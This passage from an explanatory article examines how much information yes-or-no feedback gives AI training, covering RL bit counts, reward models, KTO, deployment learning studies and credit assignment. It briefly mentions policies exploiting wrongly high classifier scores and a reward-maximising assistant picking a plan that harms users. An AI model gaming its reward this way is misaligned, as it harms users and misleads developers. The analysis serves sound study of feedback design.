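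Thumbs also save less time when the person has to examine something first. For product reviews, which participants had to read before rating, thumbs took 15.47 seconds and stars 16.39, a difference Sparling and Sen found was not statistically significant. Participants rated slightly more of the displayed items with thumbs, 73.9% against 69.5%, but too few more to make up for each rating carrying half as much information. A train confirmation is more like a product review than a film, since most of the user's effort goes into reading it. But all the measurements of information come from films, which are a matter of taste, and a booking that either meets its requirements or doesn't may have fewer levels of satisfaction to report.

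### One bit for a long attempt

A person can label a film in a few seconds, and the label applies only to that film, while one label on an AI system's work may cover an attempt that took hours. Language models write in tokens (words or pieces of words), and a single attempt at a hard problem can run to thousands of them.

Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* compares how much information a model can absorb from one example or attempt under two kinds of training. In supervised learning, the model predicts each token of an example text and is scored on how far off each prediction was, so the number of bits grows with the length of the text. In policy-gradient reinforcement learning, the model makes an attempt and receives one score, which is used to raise or lower the probability of everything it did. The number of bits therefore stays roughly constant however long the attempt is. With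 thousands of tokens per attempt, reinforcement learning provides about a thousand times less information per token than supervised learning.

The company tested a consequence of this argument using LoRA, a method that leaves a model's own weights fixed and trains a small set of additional ones. In one experiment, a model with eight billion weights made 32 attempts at each of about 10,000 mathematics problems, and a program checked the answers. At one bit per attempt, training supplied at most about 320,000 bits. The smallest version of LoRA had about three million trainable weights, more than enough to hold that much information, and it learned as well as training all eight billion did. The result fits the argument but doesn't prove it, because a small set of weights would also be enough if the model needed only a small adjustment for some other reason.

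One bit per attempt is the maximum, and most training will get less. A system that succeeds once in a thousand attempts gets an average of 0.011 bits from each verdict, or about one bit from every 88 attempts. Thinking Machines also subtracted the average score of the 32 attempts at each problem from each attempt's score, a common technique that makes learning depend on which attempts did better than the others. If all 32 succeed or all 32 fail, the differences are zero and the system learns nothing from that problem.

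*The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4 stored about three bits per token of training text, assuming about 10^12 weights and 10^13 tokens. Thinking Machines counts 5.3 million attempts in the training of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model that learned to reason by reinforcement learning. Even if each attempt supplied a full bit, together they would supply only as much information as about 1.8 million of GPT-4's 10^13 training tokens.

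When a system gives its preferred answer probability p, learning that this answer is correct carries −log2 p bits, and a verdict of right or wrong carries H(p) bits on average. These numbers are not directly comparable, because the first covers only the case in which the preferred answer is correct, while the second averages over both cases. H(p) is larger when p is above 0.5, but this does not mean that the verdict is more informative than the answer itself.

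Suppose an assistant believes the user wants one of three trains, with probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%, and proposes the first. If the user names the right train, the assistant learns 0.51 bits when it is the first, 2.32 when it is the second and 3.32 when it is the third. That averages 1.16 bits, while a yes or no to the first train averages 0.88. Anyone who knows the right answer can work out whether the proposal was right, so a yes or no never carries more information on average than the answer. The two carry the same amount only when there are two possible answers.

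### Are they the right bits?

Reinforcement learning from single verdicts nevertheless works well on language models. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a self-described speculative essay, reports that a few hundred or a few thousand training steps often take a model from barely managing a task to doing it almost perfectly. It argues that this is because most of the bits in ordinary text are irrelevant to the task, such as those that reflect an author's choice of synonym, while the verdict on an attempt concerns only whether it succeeded.

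As further support, the essay states that training a model to predict the tokens of its own successful attempts works less well than reinforcement learning, even though it provides feedback on every token. However, there is a simpler reason not to expect those extra bits to help. The model wrote the tokens itself, so they add no information about what the user wants beyond the verdicts that picked out the successful attempts. Training only on successes also discards the information in the failed attempts.

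The claim that a verdict contains only useful information holds best when a program checks the answer. The essay assumes the reward is correct, but human labels have errors of the kind described above. Even an accurate verdict doesn't show which of several thousand tokens were responsible for it.

The biggest limit on this reply, which *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* itself stresses, is that the method's success depends on the model having already learned language and much else by predicting text, a stage called pretraining. Reinforcement learning from scratch is extremely slow, and the essay gives the example of agents that needed enormous amounts of play to master simple Atari games.

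Prior knowledge matters because k bits can single out one possibility among 2^k. If a pretrained model already produces the desired behaviour once in a thousand attempts, identifying it takes about ten bits. Learning a language from yes-or-no labels alone would mean choosing among far more possibilities, and almost every early attempt would be labelled "no".

### A backflip from 900 comparisons

The best-known example of learning from little feedback is the backflip that Christiano and colleagues taught Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, in 2017. People compared pairs of clips lasting one or two seconds and gave 900 answers in less than an hour. Ignoring the option to call two clips equally good, each answer could carry at most one bit, for a total of 900 bits, or about 113 bytes. The method also allowed for people answering at random 10% of the time, which would make 5% of the answers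 wrong. At that error rate, the comparisons carried at most about 640 bits.

This small amount of information was enough because the comparisons only had to convey what counted as a backflip. OpenAI reports that the robot accumulated about 70 hours of simulated experience while the person was answering. From that experience, it could learn how its movements affected its body without any feedback on the goal.

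That goal is also short to describe in terms of the robot's sensor readings. OpenAI's researchers spent two hours writing a reward by hand, a six-line program that combines a few quantities such as backward roll and height. It produced a less elegant flip than the human comparisons did, but it shows that a few hundred characters are enough for a usable description of the goal. If the reward model had received a mass of unfamiliar data without these readings, it would first have had to learn what to measure.

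Designers also built prior knowledge into the reward model's structure before anyone gave feedback. Christiano and colleagues assumed that the value of a clip is the sum of the values of its separate moments, which suits a single backflip. *Preference Transformer* (2023) taught the Hopper robot to do a double backflip with 300 human answers, using a reward model that takes earlier moments into account. A robot trained with a reward model that scored each moment separately failed to learn it, because no single moment shows how many turns the robot has completed.

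Christiano and colleagues removed one source of hidden information. Many simulators end an attempt when the robot falls over, which reveals that falling is bad, so the researchers replaced this rule with a penalty that the robot had to learn about. But the paper's own authors, who knew the method well, gave the feedback on the backflip.

The figure of 900 doesn't apply to other tasks. On standard simulated robot tasks, training on 700 human comparisons worked nearly as well as training on the true reward. The Atari experiments used 5,500 comparisons, and results were mixed. In Qbert, the system trained on human feedback never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of the game are confusing to judge.

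The timing of the answers also affected their value. When the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start of training, the reward model captured only part of the goal. In Pong, this sometimes produced a player that avoided losing points but didn't try to score, so the same rally repeated endlessly. The early comparisons showed an untrained player's behaviour and had little bearing on a better player's choices.

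### Feedback as a limited channel

*The Alignment Bottleneck* (Cao, 2025) derives a general bound on how much information feedback can carry. It models a person as a two-stage communication channel in which what the person wants, U, shapes an inner judgement, H, which then shapes the feedback, Y. Each stage has a capacity, the most information it can pass on under the conditions the model allows. By the data-processing inequality, the feedback carries no more information about U than the smaller of the two capacities. A thumbs button limits the second stage to one bit, however carefully the user thinks.

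The bound concerns a system that has to work out which of M equally likely wishes a person has. Each wish has a suitable response, for which the loss is at most ε on a scale from 0 to 1. Treating the wish as a different one costs at least ε + Δ. If C is the capacity in bits, the average loss is at least

(ε + Δ) × (1 − (C + 1) / log2 M)

or zero if this is negative. With 1,024 possible wishes, a loss of 0 for the right response and 1 for any other, and a single yes or no, the average loss is at least 0.8. For a case this simple the formula is generous. Two possible answers can lead to at most two different responses, so the system satisfies at most one person in 512.

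Cao concludes that more labels alone cannot lower this floor. This depends on a set-up in which each piece of feedback concerns a newly drawn wish and the system must act on that one piece. The system can learn from earlier users' labels how people's answers relate to their wishes, but not what the next user wants.

When the wish stays the same, information accumulates from one label to the next. Xing proves a bound that depends on the total information in all the answers, even if the system bases each question on earlier answers. If users press the wrong button 20% of the time, each label carries at most 0.28 bits. With 1,024 possible wishes, the same kind of calculation shows that a system needs at least 29 labels to identify the right one with at most a 10% chance of error. A booking site that sees each traveller once is closer to Cao's case, while a personal assistant that serves the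 same traveller for years is closer to Xing's.

Cao also uses the same capacity to derive an upper limit on the loss of a trained system. This requires further assumptions, including that the training data come from the same mixture of wishes. One term in the limit measures how far training has moved the system from its starting point, and the paper's bound on it grows in proportion to the number of labels. If the term reached its bound, a one-bit label would leave an allowance of at least 0.59 on the scale from 0 to 1, however much data the developer collected, and the limit would guarantee little about how well the system performs.

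M counts only the wishes still possible once the system has seen the context, and the proof assumes that the context gives no further clue about which is correct. In the train booking, the context includes the user's request, whose three requirements already rule out most of the timetable. The thumb only has to convey what the request left open, such as whether the user minds changing trains.

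## How a system learns from yes-or-no labels

A training method has to turn each yes or no into a change in what the system does next time. One approach trains a model to predict the labels and uses its predictions as a reward. Another keeps a list of goals the user might have and updates their probabilities with each label. With a language model, a third approach directly makes approved answers more likely and rejected ones less likely. These approaches fail in different ways, and all of them become harder to manage when a system keeps learning from its users.

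### A success classifier as the reward

A success classifier outputs a number f between 0 and 1, its estimate of the chance of a yes. Developers usually fit it by minimising the cross-entropy, which for a single label y is

−y log f − (1 − y) log(1 − f)

Suppose the classifier outputs f = 0.9 for a train booking. The loss is 0.11 if the user presses thumbs up and 2.30 if the user presses thumbs down, so a surprising label changes the classifier much more than an expected one. If 70% of bookings of a certain kind get a thumbs up, the average loss for that kind is lowest at f = 0.7. With enough data, the classifier's output therefore approaches the fraction of those bookings that get a thumbs up.

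The developer then has to choose which number to use as the reward. If the reward is f itself, the system maximises the chance of a yes and picks Plan A, the reseller that occasionally empties the user's bank account. If the noise is logistic, using the log-odds, log(f/(1 − f)), would in principle favour Plan B. But the classifier would have to distinguish a disastrous booking from a merely bad one, which is hard because users reject both almost every time.

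Xiao and colleagues adapt the loss to labels on single moves in Atari games by assuming exactly one move is best in each situation. A yes raises the predicted probability of the labelled move. A no raises the combined probability of all the other moves but doesn't indicate which of them is best.

A success classifier typically fails on attempts unlike those in its training data. It still scores those attempts, and training for higher reward pushes the policy toward the ones whose scores are wrongly high. Xiao and colleagues guard against this by giving their network several sets of final layers, each trained on a different random sample of the labels. A move earns a bonus of 1 if the sets together predict that it is the best move and largely agree, and 0 otherwise.

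Agreement between final layers is only a rough sign of accuracy, because layers that share the rest of the network can share its mistakes. The paper's formula also measures disagreement by the spread of the moves' index numbers, so a split between moves 1 and 2 counts as a smaller disagreement than one between moves 1 and 6, although the numbering is arbitrary.

### Inferring the goal by Bayes' rule

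Bayes' rule treats each label as evidence about what the person wants. Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues (2013), in *Policy Shaping*, used it to estimate which action is right in a given situation. They assume that the person knows the right answer but that each label is correct only with probability C. If an action starts at even odds, every yes multiplies the odds that it is right by C/(1 − C), and every no divides them by the same amount. After D more yeses than noes, the probability that the action is right is

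C^D / (C^D + (1 − C)^D)

When C is 0.8 and D is 3, the probability is 0.512/(0.512 + 0.008), or about 0.98. When C is 0.55, the same three yeses bring it to only 0.65.

If the user has just one right action in mind, a label on one action is also evidence about the others. Suppose an assistant can propose three trains, and the user has said no twice to the second and twice to the third. With C at 0.8, the first train has an 89% chance of being the right one, even though the assistant has never proposed it.

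Griffith and colleagues tested this method, which they call Advise, on small versions of the games Pac-Man and Frogger, with a program as the teacher. The learner also received the game's score and multiplied the probabilities from the two sources together. They compared Advise with three methods that first convert each label into a numerical reward, and measured results on a scale where 0 is learning from the score alone and 1 is the best possible result.

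When the teacher labelled every move correctly, Advise reached 0.77 in Pac-Man and the best of the three other methods reached 0.58. When only 55% of the labels were correct, Advise did about as well as learning from the score alone, while the other three fell to between −0.33 and −2.87. With half of the moves labelled and 80% of the labels correct, Advise did better than one of the other methods in Frogger but worse than it in Pac-Man. Knowing how reliable the labels are therefore helps most when they are poor, because the learner can give them less weight.

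A real system would have to estimate C. When the true value was 0.8, a learner that assumed 0.55 gained almost nothing from the labels. A learner that assumed 1.0 learned faster than one with the correct value in these two games, but Griffith and colleagues warn that overestimating C can produce a bad policy when labels are scarce. At C = 1, a single mistaken yes is enough for the formula to give the action a 100% probability of being right.

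The formula also depends only on D, so thirteen yeses and ten noes give the same 98% as three yeses and no noes. But if 80% of labels were correct, about 18 of those 23 should agree, so a 13–10 split suggests that the true C is much lower. The formula treats each label as independent evidence, so when a user misreads the same kind of confirmation three times, it counts one mistake as three pieces of evidence.

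Advise also keeps a separate tally for every action in every situation, and even a slightly larger version of Frogger had 33,360 situations. In *Policy Shaping in Continuous State Spaces*, Wei, Kessler Faulkner and Thomaz replaced the tallies with a neural network, so that a label given in one situation also affects the estimates for similar ones. In simulations, their method matched or beat the alternatives on average across several settings.

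A system can use the same rule to infer a whole goal. Paterson, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference for Interaction-Mediated Control of a High-Dimensional Robotic Arm*, simulated an arm with three to six links and four round objects. The simulated user's goal was for the arm to touch two particular objects at the same time. The system had the number of targets but not their identities, so it began by giving each of the six possible pairs a probability of one in six.

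In each cycle, the system generates 32 or 64 candidate motions. It previews the one whose answer should tell it most about the pair, measured by mutual information. The user signals satisfaction or dissatisfaction with the preview, and the system updates the probability of each pair:

new P(pair) ∝ old P(pair) × P(answer | pair, preview)

A controller then plans a new motion, weighting each object by the probability that it is a target, and carries out only the first part of it before the next cycle starts.

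The simulated user is more likely to answer "satisfied" the better the preview is than the average candidate, so the user's standard rises as the candidates improve. The system has the exact rule for these answers, which it would not have with a real person. It also treats no complaint as satisfaction, a risky assumption for real users who often don't respond.

The arm touched both targets in 423 of 576 attempts (73%), compared with 564 (98%) when Paterson and colleagues gave the controller the targets. The user was dissatisfied with 43% to 47% of previews, so each answer had nearly a full bit of entropy, but the answers revealed little about the goal. At the end of an attempt, the pair the system rated most likely was correct 17% to 47% of the time, depending on the number of links. Guessing would be correct 17% of the time. Average uncertainty fell only from 2.6 bits to between 2.1 and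 2.4, partly because some attempts ended early when the arm succeeded.

The arm could succeed without identifying the pair because touching other objects carried no penalty. The experiment had no condition without feedback, so the 73% doesn't show how much the labels helped. The simulated user also answered exactly as the system's formula assumed. A real person's answers would follow a different pattern, and Bayes' rule can then assign a high probability to the wrong goal.

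### Training directly on good and bad answers

The method introduced in *KTO* needs no separate classifier. Its full name, Kahneman-Tversky optimisation, refers to two psychologists whose theory holds that people judge outcomes relative to a reference point and are more sensitive to losses than to gains. KTO compares the model in training, π, with a frozen copy from before this training, π_ref. For an answer a to an instruction c, it calculates

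r = log(π(a | c) / π_ref(a | c))

This number is positive if training has made the answer more likely and negative if training has made it less likely. The loss for each labelled answer is then

good answer: λ_D × (1 − σ(β(r − z)))

bad answer: λ_U × (1 − σ(β(z − r)))

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is the logistic curve, z is the reference point, β sets how steep the curve is, and λ_D and λ_U are weights for good ("desirable") and bad ("undesirable") answers. These formulas closely resemble the threshold model of satisfaction. In place of latent satisfaction u there is r, in place of the threshold t there is z, and 1/β corresponds to the size of the noise. With both weights at 1, minimising the loss maximises the average probability that such a model assigns to the labels people actually gave.

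The reference point z is the KL divergence, which is the average r of the answers that the current model would write to the same instruction. Generating those answers is slow, so KTO estimates z by matching each instruction in a batch with the answer to a different one, averaging their r, and replacing a negative average with zero. If training makes the model more likely to write polite answers of every kind, a good, polite answer has a higher r, but z rises too, so the loss barely improves. To lower the loss substantially, the model has to learn what distinguishes the good answers. In one of the paper's tests, removing z lowered the model's score on school mathematics problems from 53.5% to 49.5%.

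The weights compensate for an uneven mix of labels. *KTO* recommends making the total weight of the good answers (λ_D times their number) between 1 and 1.5 times the total weight of the bad answers (λ_U times their number). If 90% of a service's labels are yes and λ_D is 1, λ_U should be between 6 and 9. *KTO* also suggests shifting the balance toward bad answers when avoiding them matters more, as with toxic language. But every bad answer gets the same weight, however serious the failure.

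KTO typically fails by ignoring difficult examples. The logistic curve is nearly flat at both ends, so answers whose r is far from z have little influence. At a β of 0.1, a good answer whose r is 50 below z gets about one thirty-eighth of the upward push it would get at z. This protects the model if the label is wrong. But if the label is right and the answer is just hard to learn, the model may never learn it, a risk that *KTO* acknowledges.

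KTO also follows the majority when labels conflict. Suppose 60% of the labels on an answer are good and both weights are 1. With z fixed, the average probability assigned to the labels is 0.6σ + 0.4(1 − σ), or 0.4 + 0.2σ, which keeps increasing with r. KTO therefore keeps pushing the answer's probability up, a fifth as hard as it would if everyone approved. Cross-entropy would stop pushing at σ = 0.6. *KTO* presents a related property as a strength, since contradictory data then can't favour the minority's choice. But if the labels come from two groups with lasting differences, training favours the larger group's choice at the smaller group's expense.

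Binary Classifier Optimization, which *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* (2026) describes as an alternative to KTO, applies cross-entropy to r. It pushes hardest on the examples that the model gets most wrong. It also has a mathematical link to direct preference optimisation (DPO), a widely used method for learning from comparisons. If r₁ belongs to the preferred answer and r₂ to the other, DPO's loss is

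−log σ(β(r₁ − r₂)) = log(1 + e^(β(r₂ − r₁)))

Classifying the preferred answer as good and the other as bad gives a total cross-entropy of

log(1 + e^(−βr₁) + e^(βr₂) + e^(β(r₂ − r₁)))

The second expression contains two extra positive terms, so it is never smaller than the first. Lowering the classification loss therefore lowers an upper bound on the comparison loss, even if the training data contain no pairs.

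According to *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback*, cross-entropy lets a model learn from examples that KTO would neglect, and makes training more stable. But when *KTO* tested a similar change to its own loss, the mathematics score fell from 53.5% to 42.5%. The better choice may depend on how many of the difficult examples are mislabelled.

Other researchers have applied KTO to different kinds of models. *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) applies it to models that produce text by diffusion. *Preference Aligned Visuomotor Diffusion Policies for Deformable Object Manipulation* (2026) trains robots with a version that can learn from a batch containing only good or only bad attempts.

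### Learning from users in deployment

A system that keeps learning after release gets labels on its current mistakes. But its behaviour changes as it learns, and users may adapt to it, so higher ratings don't necessarily mean that the system got better. Suhr and Artzi (2022), in *Continual Learning for Instruction Following from Realtime Feedback*, designed an early experiment to separate the system's improvement from the users' adaptation.

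One study used CerealBar, a game in which a person and a computer-controlled partner collect sets of matching cards in a 3D world. The person types instructions and can press a positive or negative button at any time while the partner carries them out. The system counts each press as +1 or −1, shifts it 0.2 seconds earlier to allow for human reaction time, and adds up the presses between one action and the next. The sign of the sum becomes the reward for the earlier action.

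This gave rewards to about 63% of actions. Giving actions without a reward the reward of a later action, where one existed within eight steps, raised the share to 82%. About 7% of rewards were wrong both before and after this step.

After each round of games, the researchers retrained the partner from scratch on all the data so far, including 8,790 instructions that people had carried out for each other. Each example changes the policy in the direction

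min(1, π_new/π_old) × reward × ∇ log π_new

where π_new is the probability the policy in training gives to the action, and π_old is the probability when the partner took it. The last factor is the direction that makes the action more likely, so a negative reward makes it less likely. The ratio keeps negative labels from causing ever larger changes, because it shrinks as the probability of a rejected action falls.

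Over 11 rounds, Suhr and Artzi collected 3,368 games with 46,573 instructions, at a cost of about $16,000. Other workers judged samples of the partner's behaviour, and the share of instructions it carried out correctly rose from 66.7% to 82.1%. The researchers then deployed the first and last versions at the same time, without telling players which one they had. The last version scored 83.6%, about 13 points above the first. The first version scored 70.4%, up from its original 66.7%, because players had learned how to instruct it. Players also adapted by asking for several cards at once less often.

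Negative labels contributed to the gain. In a shorter experiment, a version that learned only from positive labels reached 76.8% in the fourth round, compared with 81.0% for the version that used both. Another version started with about a quarter of the human demonstrations and improved from 34.8% to 64.2% in five rounds. But players gave positive ratings to only 2% of their first games with it, which would be a serious problem for a commercial service.

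A more recent experiment shows how such gains can disappear. In *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026), small language models with 0.6 or 1.7 billion weights worked through 30 tasks a day and trained each night on the attempts that a judge had accepted. Training changed only a LoRA adapter, a small set of added weights. Most of the 127 runs took place in WebShop, a simulated online shop, and lasted from two weeks to a year. The table gives average scores on 50 test purchases. A score of 100 means that every purchase matched its request perfectly, and the untrained model scored about 13.

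| Who judged the attempts | Day 7 | Day 14 |
|---|---|---|
| The benchmark, which knew the true result | 62 | 63.2 |
| The simulated user, through a plain verdict | not given | 41.6 |
| The model itself | 55 | 27.0 |
| The model itself, with the user's words | 45 | 23.1 |
| Nobody (no training) | not given | 14.2 |

Models that judged themselves improved almost as fast as those that learned from the true result, then lost most of the gain. In a separate year-long experiment, the models that judged themselves with the user's words peaked at 52 around day 6 and ended at 5. The one model that learned from the true result ended the year at 61. Only the self-judging models retried rejected attempts and trained on pairs of failures and successful retries, which may explain part of the gap.

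The plain verdict was always correct, but it was rarely yes. The simulated user praised only a perfect purchase and stayed silent a fifth of the time, so each run had between zero and seven accepted attempts in two weeks. In a parallel experiment, about 250 attempts met the benchmark's looser standard of at least half marks. Three of the five runs with the plain verdict still scored 54 or more, apparently because the model had little to learn. Before training, it usually ran out of steps without buying anything. Afterwards it nearly always bought something, but its purchases matched the requests no better than before.

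Kongsilp then made the simulated users more lifelike, so that some politely thanked the model after a failure and left. A separate small model, which the nightly training never changed, used their reactions to select which attempts to accept. In three of five runs, it misclassified one to three polite goodbyes as approval on the first night, and the scores fell to 3 or below the next day. So few attempts were accepted that one mistake could make up most of a night's training.

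An improved version of this reader first checked whether a reaction was a clear verdict on the result. Four of its five runs scored between 53 and 60 on day 14. By day 60, those four had fallen to between 9 and 22, although at most 10% of the attempts they learned from were failures. They had only about two accepted attempts a day, compared with about 20 for runs that used the true result. Kongsilp leaves the cause open because earlier runs with even fewer examples kept their gains for two weeks. Limiting a run with the true result to two examples a day would test whether having so few examples caused the decline.

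The reader also failed in simulated customer service, where customers could not see whether the system had made the changes they asked for. Of the attempts the reader accepted, 80% were failures. The larger model's success rate fell from 23% to 4% in 30 days. It still fell to 13% when the true results replaced the reader's judgments, so the nightly training itself may have caused some of the decline.

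Several differences from this set-up may explain CerealBar's steadier progress. Players watched every move, only about 7% of rewards were wrong, and each round of training started from scratch and included all the old data and the human demonstrations. The WebShop models continued from the previous night's weights and reused only their 150 most recent training examples. The two studies also used different tasks and models, so we can't tell which differences mattered most.

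### When labels match richer data

Whether yes-or-no labels can replace comparisons or demonstrations depends on what a test holds equal. *KTO* trains models with its own method and with DPO on the same answers, splitting each comparison into one answer labelled good and one labelled bad for its own method. A seven-billion-weight model trained on one such data set solved 53.5% of the school mathematics problems with KTO and 40.0% with DPO. On a test of general knowledge, the scores were 58.6% and 58.2%. KTO matched or beat DPO in models of one to 30 billion weights. The settings don't seem to have favoured KTO, because the experiments generally used DPO's usual learning rate, and KTO works best with a rate two to ten times higher.

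Splitting comparisons into separate labels equalises the answers but adds no new judgements. A thousand comparisons become 2,000 labels, which still carry at most 1,000 bits of information. The split also doubles the number of training examples, so *Humanline* (2025) doubles KTO's batch size to give both methods the same number of training steps. *KTO* ran a stricter test that kept only one answer from each pair. The mathematics score fell to 50.0%, still well above DPO's. In another test, KTO matched or beat DPO after the researchers discarded 90% of the good answers.

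These labels still differ from real thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Splitting a pair marks the better answer as good even when both are poor, and a user who saw that answer alone might well have pressed thumbs down. *KTO* calls the conversion naive and predicts that a more careful one would work better. Real ratings could be better than these labels because they express an absolute judgement, or worse because each user has a different threshold and few users respond.

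*Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026) compares DPO with KTO, using model-written programs that tests had marked as passing or failing. DPO learned from pairs of one passing and one failing program, while KTO learned from individually labelled programs in the same pool. On the seven scores listed for both, the methods differed by at most 0.012, and KTO was ahead on five. KTO may have had slightly more data, because it can also use problems whose programs all passed or all failed. The result suggests that the large advantage in *KTO*'s mathematics test isn't typical. Because the labels came from automatic tests, the comparison doesn't show how either method handles a person's shifting standards.

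The best evidence on how labels compare with demonstrations comes from Suhr and Artzi, who used labels that people gave while playing a game. One version of their system learned from labelled games, and another learned from an equal number of games in which a person had played the system's role. Accuracy was similar over the three rounds for which they had enough demonstrations. But players labelled most individual actions, so each attempt at a task could supply many labels rather than one. Both versions had also started from the same human demonstrations, so the labels only had to improve a system that already carried out about 70% of instructions correctly.

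In the cases where yes-or-no labels did about as well as richer data, the labels were accurate and applied to specific pieces of work, and the models could already do part of the task. None of these cases tested thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings from ordinary users against comparisons made by the same users in the same amount of time. Developers of chatbots and booking assistants have to choose between those two kinds of feedback.

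## One verdict for many steps or many requirements

A single thumbs up or down on a train booking covers the search, the choice of train, the form and the payment, as well as three separate requirements. After a thumbs down, the system has to work out which of these was at fault, a problem called credit assignment. The problem arises when an instruction contains many requirements, because any of them could have failed. It also arises when an attempt takes many steps, because an early step may have settled the outcome long before the user saw anything.

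### Ten requirements, one answer

Suppose the user's request grows from three requirements to ten, with additions such as a quiet coach, a refundable ticket and a discount card. The assistant meets each requirement in 90% of its bookings, independently of the others, and the user presses thumbs up only when a booking meets all ten.

The chance of meeting all ten is 0.9^10, or 35%, so an assistant that is right nine times out of ten on every point still gets a thumbs down on 65% of its bookings. A thumbs up confirms every requirement at once, which makes it much more informative than a thumbs down. Ten requirements can be met or missed in 2^10 = 1,024 ways, and a thumbs down rules out only the one in which all are met. Some of the other 1,023 are more likely than others, and 59% of rejected bookings have exactly one fault, but that fault could be any of the ten. For a particular requirement,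 such as the seat, a thumbs down raises the chance that it failed only from 10% to 0.1/0.65, or 15%.

Mutual information puts a single figure on this. With a 35% chance of a yes, the label has an entropy of 0.933 bits. If the seat requirement failed, the label is certain to be a no, which leaves no entropy. If the assistant met the seat requirement, the chance of a yes is 0.9^9, or 39%, which leaves 0.963 bits. The information that the label carries about the seat is therefore

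0.933 − (0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 0.963) = 0.066 bits

The uncertainty about the seat was initially 0.47 bits, so the label removes about a seventh of it. The information loss grows quickly with the number of requirements.

| Requirements, each met 90% of the time | Chance of a yes | Patterns of failure that fit a no | Chance that a given one failed, after a no | Bits about a given one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
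| 1 | 90% | 1 | 100% | 0.47 |
| 3 | 73% | 7 | 37% | 0.21 |
| 10 | 35% | 1,023 | 15% | 0.066 |
| 20 | 12% | 1,048,575 | 11% | 0.020 |

The second row shows the original train booking, which has three requirements. A thumbs down has seven possible explanations, and the fare is the problem, alone or with another requirement, a little over a third of the time.

These figures assume a user who says yes only when every requirement is met. A user who forgives one missed requirement would approve 74% of the ten-part bookings, but the label would then carry only 0.044 bits about the seat, because a yes would no longer confirm that the seat was right.

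The same dilution makes improvements hard to detect. If a developer eliminated every fare error, the share of ten-part bookings labeled yes would rise from 34.9% to 38.7%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that rise at the usual 5% significance level, the developer would need about 2,400 labels for each version of the assistant. If the fare had its own yes-or-no label, fewer than 100 per version would be enough.

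Many vague labels together can still show what the user minded if the developer has a record of what each booking contained. In 100 bookings, about ten would lack the reserved seat, and all ten would get a thumbs down. If the seat made no difference to the user, that would happen less than 1% of the time. But this works only when faults occur separately. If the assistant finds low fares only by giving up the seat, every booking without a seat is also cheap, and no number of labels can show which of the two the user minded. To find out, the assistant would have to try some expensive bookings without a seat, which users would have to tolerate.

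### Many steps, one answer

When a task is a sequence of steps, the system usually has a complete record of what it did. *The Critical Horizon* (2026), which compares ways of inspecting long processes, notes that under what it calls outcome supervision, the learner sees what happened at every step but not whether each step was correct. Process supervision adds a label to every step. A person might instead label only some steps, such as every fifth or tenth.

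Reinforcement learning makes up for the missing labels by using many attempts. Policy-gradient training usually makes every step in an attempt more or less likely depending on how far the attempt's score is above or below the average. Suppose a task has ten steps, the system gets each one right 90% of the time, and a single mistake ruins the attempt. The average score is then 0.35, so every step in a successful attempt gets an upward push of 0.65 and every step in a failed one gets a downward push of 0.35. A wrong step always gets the downward push, while a right step appears in both kinds of attempt and gets an average push of only +0.04. Training therefore moves in the right direction on average, but 61% of the attempts that contain a given right step make that step less likely.

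In *On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback*, Chatterji, Pacchiano and colleagues (2022) proved that a system can learn from one yes or no per attempt, and worked out how fast it learns. They describe each trajectory τ by a list of d numbers, its features φ(τ). The chance of a yes follows the logistic curve from the threshold model, with the weighted sum w·φ(τ) in place of (u − t)/s.

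The system is given the features but not the weights w. After each attempt, it fits the weights to all the labels so far by minimising cross-entropy, and it uses its past attempts to estimate how the environment responds to each action. It then adds a bonus for anything it has rarely tried and chooses the policy with the highest optimistic score.

They measure success by regret, the total value lost while learning compared with acting optimally from the start, where value is the chance of a yes. Over N attempts, regret grows no faster than √N, apart from logarithmic factors. The bound on average loss per attempt therefore shrinks roughly as 1/√N, so a hundred times as many attempts cut it to about a tenth.

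The result depends on strong assumptions. The numbers of possible situations and actions must be finite, the features must be supplied in advance, and the logistic model must be correct. The guarantee can also be very weak. The simplest set of features has one weight for every combination of situation, action and step, so ten situations, five actions and twenty steps give 1,000 weights. One term in the bound grows as d^3.5 × √N, where d is the number of weights and N is the number of attempts. With 1,000 weights, and ignoring constants, it takes more than 10^21 attempts for the bound to fall below N, the largest possible regret. The algorithm may do far better than its guarantee, but the theorem is better read as a proof that learning is possible than as an estimate of how long it takes.

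Planning is also harder when the goal is to maximize the chance of a yes, because the best next action can depend on everything the system has done so far. An assistant that has already found an excellent train should avoid risks, while one that is certain to get a thumbs down otherwise has little to lose by taking them. Finding the best policy may take too much computation. Chatterji and colleagues therefore give a second, computationally efficient algorithm, which requires that the features are sums over steps and that some policy can explore every combination of them. Its regret over N attempts grows as N^(2/3), so a hundred times as many attempts reduce the average loss only to about a fifth.

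### Splitting an attempt into segments

A person could instead judge a long attempt in several pieces. *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback* (Du, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) calculates how much this helps. The system divides an attempt of H steps into m segments of equal length, and each step has a hidden reward between −r and r. At the end of each segment, the person says yes with a probability given by the logistic function of the segment's total reward. The system infers the hidden rewards from these answers, and its regret is the total hidden reward it loses, not the number of yeses.

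The regret of their algorithm contains the factor

exp(Hr / 2m)

They also prove that on some problems no algorithm can avoid a factor almost as large. For example, with 20 steps and rewards of up to 0.5, Hr is 10, and a single label on the whole attempt gives a factor of e^5, or about 148. With two segments the factor is about 12, and with five it is e, or about 2.7.

The lower bound also contains √m, which offsets part of the gain, so going from one segment to five improves the bound by a factor of about 24. Because average regret shrinks with the square root of the number of attempts, matching that improvement without splitting would take roughly 600 times as many attempts. Each split attempt needs five labels, so the saving in labels is closer to a factor of 120.

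The exponential comes from the flat ends of the logistic curve. Suppose the best plan earns a total reward of 10 and a slightly worse one earns 9. If a rater judges each plan as a whole, the best plan gets a yes 99.995% of the time and the worse one 99.988%, a difference of one extra no in about 13,000 attempts. If the rater instead judges five equal segments separately, the best plan earns 2 per segment and the worse one 1.8. The chances of a yes on each segment are then 88.1% and 85.8%, so the worse plan gets one extra no in about nine attempts at the whole plan.

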